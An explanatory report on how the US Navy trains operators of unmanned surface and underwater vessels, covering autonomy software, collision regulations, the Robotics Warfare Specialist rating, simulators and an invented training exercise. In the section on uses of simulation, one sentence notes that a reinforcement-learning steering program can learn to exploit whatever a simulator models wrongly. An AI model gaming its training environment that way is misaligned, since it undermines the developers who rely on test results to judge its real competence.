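# Unmanned maritime systems in military training and simulation: how operators are trained, autonomous vessels tested and both supervised at sea

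## The vessels, their operators and the uses of simulation

Unmanned maritime systems are boats, ships and submersibles that sail without a crew, together with the consoles, radio links and people that run them remotely. Navies use them to watch an area for weeks at a time, hunt for mines and submarines, survey the seabed and, in some plans, carry missiles. An unmanned surface vessel (USV) sails on the surface under remote control, its own software or both. An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) dives and follows a mission plan, usually with little or no contact with its operators. People still plan the voyage, watch the screens and step in when something goes wrong. Simulation has become a way to train these people, measure their performance and develop the software they watch.

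### Surface vessels and underwater vehicles

The US Navy has sorted its unmanned surface vessels (USVs) mainly by length. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025), a medium USV is less than 200 feet (61 metres) long and displaces under 500 tons, about the size of a patrol craft. Its first task was to be surveillance and targeting. A large USV is 200 to 300 feet long, displaces 1,000 to 2,000 tons, and was to carry anti-ship and land-attack missiles in 16 to 32 launch tubes. Both sizes leave directly from the pier. Crewed ships and submarines carry smaller craft to sea and use them to extend their own reach.

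These labels are not fixed. In 2025 the Navy merged the medium and large programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) records. Yet in the autumn of 2026 it announced the purchase of 30 vessels under the old "medium" name, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* (2026). The Navy also expected its large "unmanned" vessels to carry a few crew members at times while it worked out the technology. But in December 2025 Congress barred construction contracts for the first Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy certifies that the design omits the support systems a crew would need.

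The best current example of the medium class is Seahawk. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the trimaran, 42 metres long and 145 tons, sailed with the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* in the autumn of 2026, the first vessel of its kind to deploy with a carrier group. The acting Navy secretary called it "large-sized", though it is medium by the Navy's own measurements. He also spoke of "more guns", but *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive) reports that Seahawk was unarmed when delivered in 2021 and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The large class has prototypes, such as *Ranger* and *Nomad* from the Pentagon's Overlord project. US forces in the Middle East have also used another autonomous craft, Saronic Technologies' Corsair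 II, to rescue two helicopter pilots; The Straits Times does not give the craft's size.

The largest underwater vehicle is Orca, which is roughly the size of a subway car. The Navy wants to use it, among other things, to covertly lay Hammerhead, a mine that is tethered to the seabed and releases a torpedo against submarines. The Navy bought five Orca prototypes in 2019 and later had to postpone their delivery to between 2023 and 2025. The next size down is the large-diameter class, for which the Navy was planning a vehicle called Snakehead in 2020, according to USNI News. The medium class includes Razorback, which images the ocean floor. Crews launch it from the shore or from a ship's deck, and it can reach water too deep, too shallow or too dangerous for a submarine. Fleet deployments of Razorback began in the 2021 fiscal year, according to The Cipher Brief. The Navy also used UUVs in 2026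 to clear sea mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

### From sensor to operator

On a crewed ship, the officer of the watch looks out of the window, decides what to do, and gives a helm order. An unmanned vessel divides this work among a chain of sensors, autonomy software, a data link, an operations centre and an operator, and an error at an early stage carries through to later ones.

Navies and their contractors keep most of their autonomy software secret, so the clearest descriptions are civilian. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) divides the software into three modules. The navigation module estimates the vessel's position and motion from satellite positioning, motion sensors, radar, cameras and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio. The guidance module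 uses this information to plan a path, a series of waypoints that avoids land and other vessels. The control module calculates the engine and rudder commands that keep the vessel on the path.

How much judgement hides inside those modules becomes plain in a small research boat that Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, sent 3.4 nautical miles along the Charles River in Boston. Its radar makes one full turn every 2.5 seconds. After each turn the software lays the echoes over a chart, discards any echo that touches land, and treats the rest as possible vessels. It then follows each one with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something from imperfect measurements. The filter assumes that the other vessel holds its course and speed, predicts where it should be at the next radar turn, and corrects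 the prediction by part of the error:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, is large when the radar is more reliable than the prediction and small when it is less reliable. Suppose a boat has been moving west at 5 metres a second. The filter predicts that it is now 12.5 metres further west, but the radar shows it only 11 metres further. With a gain of 0.5 on position, the new estimate is 11.75 metres.

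To match echoes to boats, the program searches only within 25 metres of each boat's last position, because the researchers thought it very unlikely that anything on the Charles would exceed 10 metres a second. Faster traffic would require a wider search. A boat close to the bank can also vanish because its echo merges with the land. The program then continues the track by prediction alone for up to two radar turns, about five seconds. Because the display depends on these assumptions, a river that looks empty to the operator may still have boats on it.

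The data link carries the picture to the operator and commands back to the vessel, but with some delay, and it sometimes fails. For surface vessels, the link can be good enough for continuous monitoring. Under water, it is so slow and intermittent that the commander of the Navy's UUV squadron expected operators to be far more hands-off, USNI News reported.

The operations centre that controls an unmanned vessel may be ashore or aboard another ship. In 2020 the Navy's surface development squadron planned a centre in San Diego, which its commodore believed would be the first ashore with a fleet crew. Junior officers with ship-handling experience and senior enlisted sailors were to keep a 24-hour watch over an Overlord vessel during a voyage of some weeks, sitting beside the engineers who had written the control software. Putting the centre on a warship shortens the link to the unmanned vessels,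 but losing that ship may leave them without anyone in command, which is the subject of Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026).

The operator needs all this equipment to provide situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vessel, what it means and what will happen next. These three parts can fail separately. An operator may see a radar contact and not realise that it is a ferry on a crossing course, or may realise this but misjudge how soon the two vessels will meet. A watchkeeper aboard is helped by the motion of the deck, the sound of the engine and the view out of the window, while an operator ashore has only the information that the designers chose to send.

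### Who is steering

Under remote control, a person steers the vessel from elsewhere. The caption to an April 2026 Navy photograph in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) describes a Robotics Warfare Specialist, a sailor who specializes in unmanned systems, operating Seahawk through a "local teleoperated control system". Under supervised autonomy, the software steers while a person watches and can intervene. Control can pass to the operator in two ways. In a handover, the software detects a problem and gives the operator control. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control, which is harder because the software gives no warning. Under full autonomy, the software completes the task with nobody in a position to intervene, as is normal for a submerged UUV out of contact.

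Public claims often leave the level of autonomy unclear. Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC and with Carrier* (2026) carries a claim from Leidos, the company behind Seahawk and its sister vessel Sea Hunter, that Sea Hunter "operated autonomously" for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. That could describe a voyage that a watch team monitored throughout or one that nobody monitored, and the difference matters to anyone interested in the operators.

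The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a scale of four degrees:

1. a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

The scale mixes where the people are with who makes the decisions. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is aboard. Supervised autonomy, the arrangement that most concerns navies at present, has no degree of its own and falls somewhere between three and four. A vessel may also change degree during a voyage, as Seahawk would whenever a sailor takes the controls from its software. The IMO devised the degrees for a review of its own regulations, and they work poorly outside it. Crossley, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, written for a ship insurer,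 reports that forms now ask owners for their ship's "degree of autonomy" and that this confuses the operators of conventional ships. The plainer terms remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy better describe who does what at a given moment.

### The collision regulations

A vessel must follow the same traffic rules whether a person or software is steering it. The 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) applies to vessels on the high seas and on the navigable waters connected to them. Two of its rules hold at all times. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and every other available means, sufficient to assess fully the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 8 requires that any action to avoid a collision be positive and made in ample time, and that a change of course or speed be large enough to be easily noticed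 from the other vessel. A series of small corrections is bad practice because it may go unnoticed.

The next group applies to vessels in sight of one another, and the three meeting situations are:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** The vessel that comes up from behind keeps clear. "Behind" has an exact meaning here, more than 22.5 degrees abaft the other vessel's beam, the beam being the line straight out to the side.
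- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two power-driven vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The power-driven vessel that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids passing ahead.

In overtaking and crossing, one vessel is the give-way vessel and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed so that the other can predict its movements. The stand-on vessel may act once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to take action, and must act when the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

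Apart from that one angle, these rules contain almost no numbers. They don't define "well clear" as a distance, or "early" and "ample time" in minutes. Seafarers interpret these terms from experience, and "well clear" can reasonably mean two miles in open ocean and fifty metres on a river. A program needs a numerical threshold, which somebody has to choose, and the developers of two systems with different thresholds can both claim to comply with the rules.

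Meyers and colleagues programmed the Boston boat to check first whether the other vessel is ahead. The software then subtracts one heading from the other and classifies the encounter using ranges of angles the researchers chose themselves. For each type of encounter, it marks a forbidden zone around the other vessel and plans a path outside it. The researchers also have their boat overtake on the right and present this as a requirement of the COLREGs, although Rule 13 prescribes no side. Always overtaking on the right may be safe, but a tester who took the program as the standard would mark down a correct manoeuvre on the left.

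### When and how closely two vessels will meet

The usual starting point for such thresholds is the closest point of approach, the moment at which two vessels will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. It yields two numbers, the time until that moment and the distance between the vessels when it comes. Let **r** be the position of the other vessel measured from own vessel, and **v** the other vessel's velocity minus own vessel's velocity. Then

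time to closest point of approach: t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

distance at closest point of approach: d = |**r** + t**v**|

The dot stands for the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. A negative t means that the vessels are already moving apart.

In one example, own vessel is heading north at 10 knots (nautical miles an hour), and another vessel, 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, is heading west at 10 knots. The other vessel's relative position **r**, written as (east, north), is (3, 3). Its velocity is (−10, 0) and own vessel's is (0, 10), so the relative velocity **v** is (−10, −10). Then **r** · **v** = −60 and **v** · **v** = 200, so the time to closest approach, t, is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. By then **r** is (3 − 3, 3 − 3), so the distance between the vessels, d, is zero, and they will collide if neither changes course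 or speed. The vessels are crossing and the other is to the north-east, on own vessel's starboard side, so own vessel must give way.

If own vessel turns 60 degrees to starboard at once and keeps its speed, the same formulas give a passing distance of 2.1 nautical miles, behind the other vessel. The same turn gives 0.7 miles after a 12-minute wait and about 0.24 miles (440 metres) after 16 minutes, even before allowing for the time a real hull takes to turn. An operator may use up this time noticing the problem, understanding it and taking control.

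The result is also only as accurate as the tracking. If the software misjudges the other vessel's course by five degrees and has it heading slightly south of west, the calculated distance rises from zero to about 340 metres, and a collision appears on the screen as a near miss. The calculation also assumes steady course and speed, but ferries turn and fishing boats stop. Waltz and Okhrin therefore use the closest point of approach as one part of a broader measure of risk, along with the ship domain, an area around a ship that other vessels should stay out of.

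### Three uses of simulation

Much of the appeal of simulation is that it can easily reproduce crossings like this one, which are dangerous to stage at sea. But "simulation" refers to three different activities, and a simulator that is good for one may be useless for another.

An operator simulator connects the operator's console to a simulated vessel. It has to reproduce accurately what the operator experiences through that console: the displays, the alarms, the lag between a command and its effect, and realistic traffic, including boats that ignore the rules. Failures matter as much as traffic. The surface squadron's commodore told USNI News that operators have to understand the "cascading effects" when things start to go wrong, and they will not learn this from a simulator in which each fault occurs alone. Detailed hull physics is arguably less important, provided the simulated vessel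 responds to the helm in a way the operator will recognise on the real one. The proper test of a simulator is transfer of training, which is how much practice in it improves performance on the real system.

Measuring how well people supervise requires controlled conditions. Every participant must face the same situation, and experts must decide in advance whether intervening is correct, so that there is a standard for scoring responses. The warning time and the other demands on the operator's attention should also resemble those of a real watch. An experimenter can script good and bad manoeuvres instead of running the autonomy software, because participants see only a proposed route on a chart. The results describe the operators and the display, but do not show whether real software would have proposed those routes.

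Training software places the heaviest demands on a simulator. Waltz and Okhrin use reinforcement learning to teach a program to steer. The program tries actions repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for good results, part of it for obeying the COLREGs. The simulator must reproduce how the ship moves, what the sensors report (with their gaps and errors) and how other vessels react, because a program can learn to exploit any of these that the simulator gets wrong. Their simulator models a 320-metre tanker on a calm sea, with no wind, waves or current. They acknowledge that transferring such learning to real ships remains an open problem and depends heavily on the quality of the simulator. Testing has the same limitation, since passing a thousand simulated encounters on a calm sea does not show that a program can handle rougher conditions.

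Simulation can miss some errors because the builders did not think to model the conditions that cause them. The Navy's UUV squadron took a test vehicle called LTV-38 to sea as a stand-in for a larger future vehicle. The squadron kept it at anchor, although its designers had assumed it would always be moving, and it developed navigation errors. A simulator built on the designers' assumption would have had no reason to include an anchored vehicle, and the fault was found only because operators used the real vehicle in their own way.

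## How the US Navy trains the people who run its unmanned vessels

The sailors who took LTV-38 to sea had previously worked on weapons and navigation in submarines. Most arrived without knowing how to operate an unmanned system, and in 2020 their commander, Rob Patchin, described the squadron as "learning as we go", according to USNI News. The Navy has since created an enlisted occupation for this work, a career path for officers and several new units, but it has published far less about the training itself. Almost all the public evidence is military, and much of it comes from Navy press offices or from trainees writing for them, so it shows what trainees did more clearly than how well they did it.

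### From one experiment to a set of squadrons

The Navy's work on training operators for surface vessels began with an Overlord vessel that still belonged to the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. In 2020 Captain Hank Adams, commodore of the surface development squadron, wanted his sailors to command it at sea from the planned San Diego centre. No course existed, so his squadron wrote a job qualification requirement, which sets out what a sailor must know and do before standing a watch, and Adams signed standing orders for the watch itself. He expected the voyage to test both documents and to show how many people a watch needs and what its screens should display.

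Adams's junior officers already knew ship-handling and the collision regulations, so they mainly had to learn to work with unmanned vessels. He expected no cultural resistance to this, because for young sailors "it's just another screen", though supervising a vessel through a screen is harder than accepting the technology.

Both commanders also worried about losing the people they had trained. The Navy records enlisted skills with Navy Enlisted Classification codes and officers' extra skills with additional qualification designators. In 2020 it had neither for USV operators. A sailor could learn the job, move to a destroyer and never return to USVs. Adams wanted a record that would let the Navy bring an operator back years later as a supervisor.

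The Navy set up its first unit for unmanned surface craft, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One, in 2022, according to Halldale's *Insights on US Navy's New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*. Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron (USVRON) 3 followed in May 2024, according to *Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). USVRON 1, at Port Hueneme in California, works on medium vessels, while USVRON 3 runs a small craft called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

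### The Robotics Warfare Specialist rating

In February 2024 the Navy announced a new rating (enlisted occupation) for unmanned systems, the Robotics Warfare Specialist. USNI News' *Navy Introduces New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) described the plan to fill it with both serving sailors and new recruits. The rating covers unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, and surface and underwater craft, which its members both operate and repair. Christian Butler, a chief at USVRON 3 and former electronics technician, told Sanders (2025), in *Where Robots Dare*, that the new job means being able "to operate the system you just fixed".

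Serving sailors in paygrades E4 (petty officer third class) to E9 (master chief) can convert if they hold one of seven classification codes. Halldale obtained a description of each from the Navy's personnel office:

| Code | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| 757B | Supervising expeditionary underwater vehicles, for example in mine countermeasures |
| 789A | Operating underwater vehicles, from planning a sortie to analysing its data |
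| 799B | Operating and maintaining the Mk 18, an underwater vehicle for mine warfare |
| 803A | Maintaining unmanned aircraft |
| 825G | Maintaining expeditionary unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and ground systems |
| 826G | Operating the same mix of expeditionary systems |
| 838A | Operating and maintaining unmanned aircraft for naval special warfare |

None of the seven is for surface vessels alone. Even 826G, which nominally includes them, has a job description that mostly covers flight missions and ground control stations. A sailor can therefore enter the rating as an experienced operator without having run an unmanned boat, and would have to learn about crossing traffic and the collision regulations after arriving at a USV squadron.

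Applicants must also be US citizens, obtain a security clearance and score at least 222 in total on four parts of the military aptitude test, two of which are always mathematical. The U.S. Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024) is inconsistent about whether sailors need a code. One passage allows the Navy to screen sailors without one for selection, but another makes a code compulsory. The Navy's current page on the rating requires a code.

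Recruits have been able to join the rating directly since 27 August 2024, when the first one took the oath in Phoenix, according to a U.S. Navy photo caption (2024). The initial plan was for them to attend the electronics technicians' "A" school, which teaches new sailors the basics of an occupation, and then a "C" school, which teaches a particular system. This would give them a good grounding in circuits and radios, but there is no obvious reason for an electronics course to teach how to keep a watch on a moving vessel.

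A few sailors have entered the rating a third way, by enlisting without an occupation and choosing one later. *Pioneers of the Future* (Basharat and Carley, 2025), a Navy video, shows a group of these sailors, who took an intense six-week course at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Academy in Pittsburgh.

### What the rating requires

The U.S. Navy updated its occupational standards for the rating, *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), in April 2026. The standards assign each task to a paygrade, and a reader can follow the tasks through a single mission.

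An E4 calculates how much fuel or energy the vehicle will use, works out its depth or distance limits, checks the charts and prepares a plan. An E5 then develops the plan, allows for the weather and sea, marks exclusion zones on the chart and briefs it. An E6 validates the plan, and an E7, a chief petty officer, approves it.

Once the vehicle is under way, an E4 pilots it, monitors the vehicle and the control station, and changes the mission parameters when necessary. E4s also launch and recover the vehicle, while an E5 supervises. During the mission, the E4 also uses radar, sonar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), matches contacts across sensors, queries ships' AIS signals and reports contacts as they appear.

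Afterwards, an E4 downloads the log files and sensor data, analyses and archives them, and writes reports, for instance on the sounds a vehicle recorded. An E5 supervises the processing and updates the tactical databases, and an E6 checks the data and the reports. If an underwater vehicle has been out of contact, its downloaded data may be the first information anyone has about what happened on the mission.

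For E4s and E5s, the standards list about 80 maintenance tasks and 21 for operating the vehicle. This count is a crude measure because "pilot" is a single entry, while repairs have a separate entry for each subsystem. Still, it suggests that the Navy expects these sailors to be technicians who also operate the vehicle. The lists for planning, vehicle operation, sensor operation and post-mission analysis omit the collision regulations and have no task for deciding when to take control from the software. "Pilot" and "monitor" may be meant to include both. The standards also apply to aircraft and submersibles, so this detail may be left to the courses for each vehicle. But Adams chose his 2020 watch partly for its knowledge of the collision regulations, and a sailor can now meet every operating task on the list without being specifically tested on them.

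Simulation appears once in the standards, as a core task requiring every E4 to be able to "operate" simulators of the vehicles. The standards do not specify which simulators sailors must use, for how many hours, or what they must achieve in them.

### A school with no opening date

The Navy expected to launch the rating's own "A" school by fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. There is no public sign that it has opened. In March 2025 Sanders described the training pipeline as still in development. The August 2026 version of the Navy's page on the rating explains at length how to convert to it but does not mention a school. The Navy has not published the school's length, its syllabus or the simulation it will use.

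The closest thing to a training timetable is a career chart in the U.S. Navy's *NEOCS Package for the Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*, an undated planning document. The chart allows about nine months for all initial training. Recruit training takes ten weeks of that, leaving roughly six and a half months for an "A" school marked "TBD" and a "C" school for the sailor's particular platform. New specialists then go to helicopter squadrons, unmanned patrol squadrons or bomb-disposal units for their first sea tour. The chart is a weak guide to how the Navy would train a boat operator because it omits the USV squadrons, even though USVRON 3 already has specialists.

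Recruits are entering the U.S. Navy's robotics warfare specialist rating at the lowest paygrades. The Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2025), a one-page count of the rating, lists 396 sailors on 5 December 2025, 28 of them in the three lowest paygrades. *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2026) lists 461 on 17 July 2026, 54 of them in those paygrades. The counts do not show which school the sailors attended.

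The July figure puts the rating at 102% of its authorised strength. Much of that improvement came from a lower target, which the Navy had cut from 514 to 452 since December. Against the old target, the rating would be at 90%. It is also short of sailors at E4, the grade that does most of the hands-on work under the standards. In July it had 16 sailors for 48 positions at E4, and 143 for 120 positions at E6. Until the recruits move up, more senior sailors presumably do much of the piloting themselves, which may be an advantage while the equipment is new.

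### Officers who start with unmanned vessels

The Navy added an unmanned path for its surface warfare officers, called Surface Warfare Officer – Unmanned (SWO-U), rather than creating an officer specialty to match the new rating. *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the path's first two junior officers, Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie, had finished a twelve-month tour at USVRON 1 by March 2026. During the tour they supported operations and exercises, planned missions, led sailors and dealt with the companies that build the vessels.

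At the end, both qualified as Unmanned Surface System Specialists. This is an additional qualification designator, the kind of record Adams had asked for in 2020. Davidson does not give its requirements, so it is unclear whether it certifies that an officer can safely supervise a vessel or mainly that he has completed the tour.

From there they went to the Basic Division Officer Course and then to a first warship, where they were to earn their surface warfare qualifications. In 2020, by contrast, Adams staffed his operations centre with officers who already had those qualifications. Starting with unmanned vessels lets young officers learn the technology early and take that knowledge to the crewed fleet, a role Close described as a liaison between the two. But they spend a year around autonomous vessels before they have much experience of judging traffic from a ship's bridge. Later tours alternate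 between warships and unmanned commands, so this problem should shrink as the first officers return.

USVRON 1 recruits for this path through summer visits. In 2025 it trained 25 midshipmen, trainee officers from the Naval Academy and university programmes, on the control software for its vessels, according to *Midshipmen Earn Elite 'Blue Chip' Assignments* (2025) from DVIDS, the US military's media service. One midshipman described a three-week stay. The squadron then offered two of the midshipmen reserved places after graduation, with a year on unmanned vessels and three years on a conventional ship. So few experienced people are available that those who have just learned the work soon have to teach it. Xie, the squadron's training officer, coordinated the visit during his own first tour.

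### One trainee sequence at BALTOPS 2026

The most detailed public account of someone learning to run an unmanned vessel comes from three trainees who spent the summer of 2026 with Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32 in Gdynia, Poland. The division was taking part in BALTOPS, a Baltic exercise with more than 20 NATO nations. In Quinn, Bartram and Nicholas, in *Reflections from the Fleet*, a newly commissioned ensign and two midshipmen describe how they moved from watching to controlling a GARC:

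1. They watched the operations centre for a few days, asked the sailors questions and followed the checks before and after each run.
2. They ran a number of simulations in Lattice, the division's control software, with field representatives from Anduril, the defence company that makes it. These included a new version, 1.3.
3. They stood watch as log keepers.
4. They took over as operators and controlled a GARC for several hours in rough seas, during complex manoeuvres with other navies.

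The order makes sense because a log keeper has to follow everything that happens on a watch but cannot steer the boat off course. The trainees had learned the screens in simulations before they began recording how operators used them. The new software version also shows why one course is not enough, since an update can change displays that an operator has just learned.

The trainees also worked on the boats. Maintenance sailors taught them how the engine, cooling and hydraulics fit together. While under way with the Royal Navy, the trainees spent hours learning to use a separate safety remote control, and they practised towing a GARC from a British vessel as an emergency drill. This experience probably helps operators better understand what a console warning means for the people who have to recover the boat.

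The trainees' account leaves out most of what an instructor elsewhere would need to copy the sequence. It does not give the number of simulations or the faults and sea conditions they included, and it mentions no score or test that the trainees had to pass before taking charge of a real boat. It is also unclear whether they steered the boat by hand or supervised its software. The trainees believed that the watches had prepared them for commissioning, but nobody compared them with officers who had not stood them. They were also summer visitors, and the division may train its permanent operators for longer and test them more strictly.

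### The Naval Academy's summer block

The U.S. Naval Academy in Annapolis added unmanned systems to its summer training in July and August 2026. The academy's *USNA Integrates Robotics & Autonomous Systems for Summer Training* (2026) calls the training block "YP NEXT", after the yard patrol craft on which midshipmen learn seamanship. Midshipmen launched unmanned systems from these 100-foot (30-metre) boats for the first time.

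The block began ashore, where companies demonstrated their vehicles and taught midshipmen to handle them. The midshipmen then joined a "simulated evolution" that the academy had developed with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. According to the War Department (formerly the Defense Department), they used custom-coded search patterns to map the water, track and identify targets, and simulate the destruction of threats. "Evolution" is a naval term for an exercise, so this may have been a practice mission with real vehicles and pretend targets, although the department's description also fits an operator simulator on a computer.

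The midshipmen then sailed through Chesapeake Bay and into the Atlantic, practising navigation and damage control throughout. They visited a factory for unmanned surface vessels in Baltimore, worked with marine scientists at a University of Delaware boot camp and met naval special warfare operators at Little Creek, Virginia. The training is an introduction for future officers of many kinds and does not qualify anyone to stand a watch over an unmanned vessel. The academy plans to use what it learned to add the subject to all four years of study.

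### Teachers, standards and results

In March 2024 a Navy spokesperson told Halldale that Navy personnel taught most courses on unmanned systems and that contractors taught only those on "relatively new" platforms. Most unmanned surface vessels are new, so this exception is broad. Anduril's staff ran the simulations in Gdynia, and companies taught much of the block at Annapolis. Contractors know the software best and can explain an update the day it arrives. They also have a commercial interest in the product, so the Navy needs its own instructors to teach where the product fails. Some sailors learn without a teacher. In Gdynia the trainees watched sailors from another unit, Task Force 66, unpack a new craft, the Kraken K3 Scout, and work out how to run it from the manuals.

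The same spokesperson said that courses generally start with e-learning and go on to practical training in a laboratory or in the field. The balance varies by platform. The Navy has not published how it divides training hours between classroom, simulator and sea for either the rating or SWO-U.

The Navy has also published no pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous crossings an operator must recognise, or how quickly, before the Navy lets that person watch a vessel alone. Squadrons may well have internal pass marks, as Adams's squadron did in 2020 when it wrote its job qualification requirement.

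The only performance result comes from the six-week course in Pittsburgh, which Carnegie Mellon University developed with the Office of Naval Research, piloted in 2024 and then ran a second time. The university's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI* describes a course that starts with simple circuits and ends with AI-assisted drones and ground vehicles, using nearly a dozen robots on land, in the air and on water. In the final competition, sailors had a few hours to learn an unfamiliar ground vehicle, drive it through a tented course and identify objects from the data it collected. They also used the data to train an image-recognition model to find one of the objects in long stretches of video.

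Sailors who had taken the course "significantly outperformed" a comparison group, including on the AI task. The university gives no scores or group sizes, and does not say who was in the comparison group or whether they had any training. It also designed both the course and the competition, so a good result partly shows that the course prepared sailors for the university's own test. None of the tasks it describes involved supervising a vessel in traffic. Researchers are still analysing how much the sailors remember over time.

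The course does test an important idea, though. Mike Natali, who runs the programme at the Office of Naval Research, argues that knowing one system is no longer enough and that sailors need general skills to learn the next one quickly. The Navy's "C" schools instead teach a particular platform. Natali's argument has some support from Gdynia, where the base had at least four types of unmanned craft that summer. But an operator with only general knowledge of robots will not know how long a GARC takes to turn in a heavy sea, and misjudging that can cause a collision. Operators probably need both kinds of course. The Navy has not yet announced whether the Pittsburgh material will become part of formal training.

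Other navies have published too little for a close comparison, but the US Army offers a partial one. In October 2026 it inducted its first ten robotics technicians, warrant officers who must complete a 19-week course and build drones that navigate without GPS or radio, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). The Army made this a separate job because it did not want to burden its special forces soldiers with another complex skill. The technicians advise commanders and solve problems in the field, but they do not keep watch over vessels at sea. The Navy has not published the length of the course at its planned school, as the Army has for its technicians.

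The Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, which the Navy announced at Little Creek in September 2026, may make training more uniform. According to *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026), the centre will first train its own sailors to use the systems in combat and develop a way of teaching that the whole Navy can adopt. It will also write guidelines for missions in which operators may lose contact with their vehicles. But the centre will not command the existing unmanned units or take over their responsibilities, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. The squadrons can therefore keep experimenting in their own ways, and the centre will have to persuade them if it wants every operator to meet the same standard.

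## Inside an operator simulator, and whether the practice carries over to sea

The US Navy's occupational standards require robotics specialists to operate simulators but do not specify which ones. The most detailed descriptions of such simulators come from the companies that sell them, which describe the features at length but say very little about results. A simulator can look convincing and still teach little that helps at sea. Navies have published more about simulators for crewed ships, though much of it concerns hours of practice and trainees' opinions.

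### Two simulators and their parts

Greensea IQ, a subsea robotics company, makes Bayonet, a robot that crawls along the seabed. According to European Security & Defence's *Greensea IQ Launches Bayonet AUGV Operator Training Simulator* (2026), the company's simulator keeps the operator's console but replaces the robot with a game engine, the kind of software that runs video games. The trainee gives commands through the same software that controls the robot on real missions. The game engine calculates how the robot would move and returns camera video and simulated sonar. The trainee can supervise the robot while it drives itself or pilot it directly.

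According to the company's announcement in Marine Technology News, *Greensea IQ Launches Bayonet AUGV Training Simulator*, all the robot's autonomous functions work in the simulator. These include obstacle avoidance, closer inspection of a target, and automatic target recognition, in which software picks out objects of interest from sensor data. The instructor can load the geography and depths of a real place, set the conditions, put targets on the seabed and watch from a separate console. Greensea also offers the simulator for rehearsing missions.

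*Unmanned Surface Vessel (USV) Simulator* (2021), a brochure from the Singaporean engineering company ST Engineering, describes a simulator for training the operator of a single surface vessel. The trainee uses a replica console that shows simulated camera views all around the vessel, an infrared picture, AIS signals from nearby ships and the vessel's own condition. The instructor's station holds the lesson plans, generates the other traffic, injects faults and records the run. Buyers can add a sound system that imitates the long-range loudspeaker some vessels use to warn others off.

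ST Engineering argues that beginners need hours of practice to learn the console, and that practising on a real vessel endangers that vessel and nearby traffic. This is a good argument for having a simulator, but it applies equally to a mediocre one. The brochure does not list radar among the simulated sensors, although Tham (2025) reports in *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters* that Singapore's own patrol USVs navigate by radar and cameras. Neither company mentions delays or dropouts in the data link. A navy choosing a simulator would need to ask about both, because an operator who has practised only with an instant response will find the real vessel sluggish.

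### One exercise from briefing to replay

The following exercise is invented, but it relies on the kinds of functions that the two companies list.

The instructor chooses a night patrol with passing showers and adds ferries, fishing boats and a small cargo vessel with its AIS switched off. The cargo vessel is on the crossing course worked out earlier, 18 minutes from a collision. The instructor also sets one camera to fail ten minutes into the crossing.

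The trainee studies the chart, plots the patrol route, checks the vessel's condition and starts the mission. The software then steers while the trainee watches. Much of the run should be as dull as a real watch, because a trainee who expects frequent emergencies will be more alert than operators are at sea.

When the camera fails, the trainee starts working through the fault procedure. Two minutes later the cargo vessel appears to starboard on the infrared image. The software has no AIS signal from the cargo vessel and has lost track of it in the rain, so it keeps the trainee's vessel on course. The trainee notices the shape, hesitates, then takes control at minute 16 and turns 60 degrees to starboard, and the vessels miss each other.

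The instructor's replay shows that the cargo vessel was visible from minute 12, when the same turn would have left 0.7 nautical miles between the two vessels. At minute 16 it left about 440 metres. Without the replay, the trainee might count the run as a success. The instructor now has to find out why the trainee didn't turn sooner, because each possible mistake calls for different practice. The trainee may not have looked at the infrared picture, may have taken the shape for a boat that was moving away, or may have recognised the danger and misjudged the time left. In the next run, the instructor can have the software detect the vessel and turn correctly, so that the trainee should not intervene. Without such runs, trainees may learn to take over whenever a contact appears on the screen.

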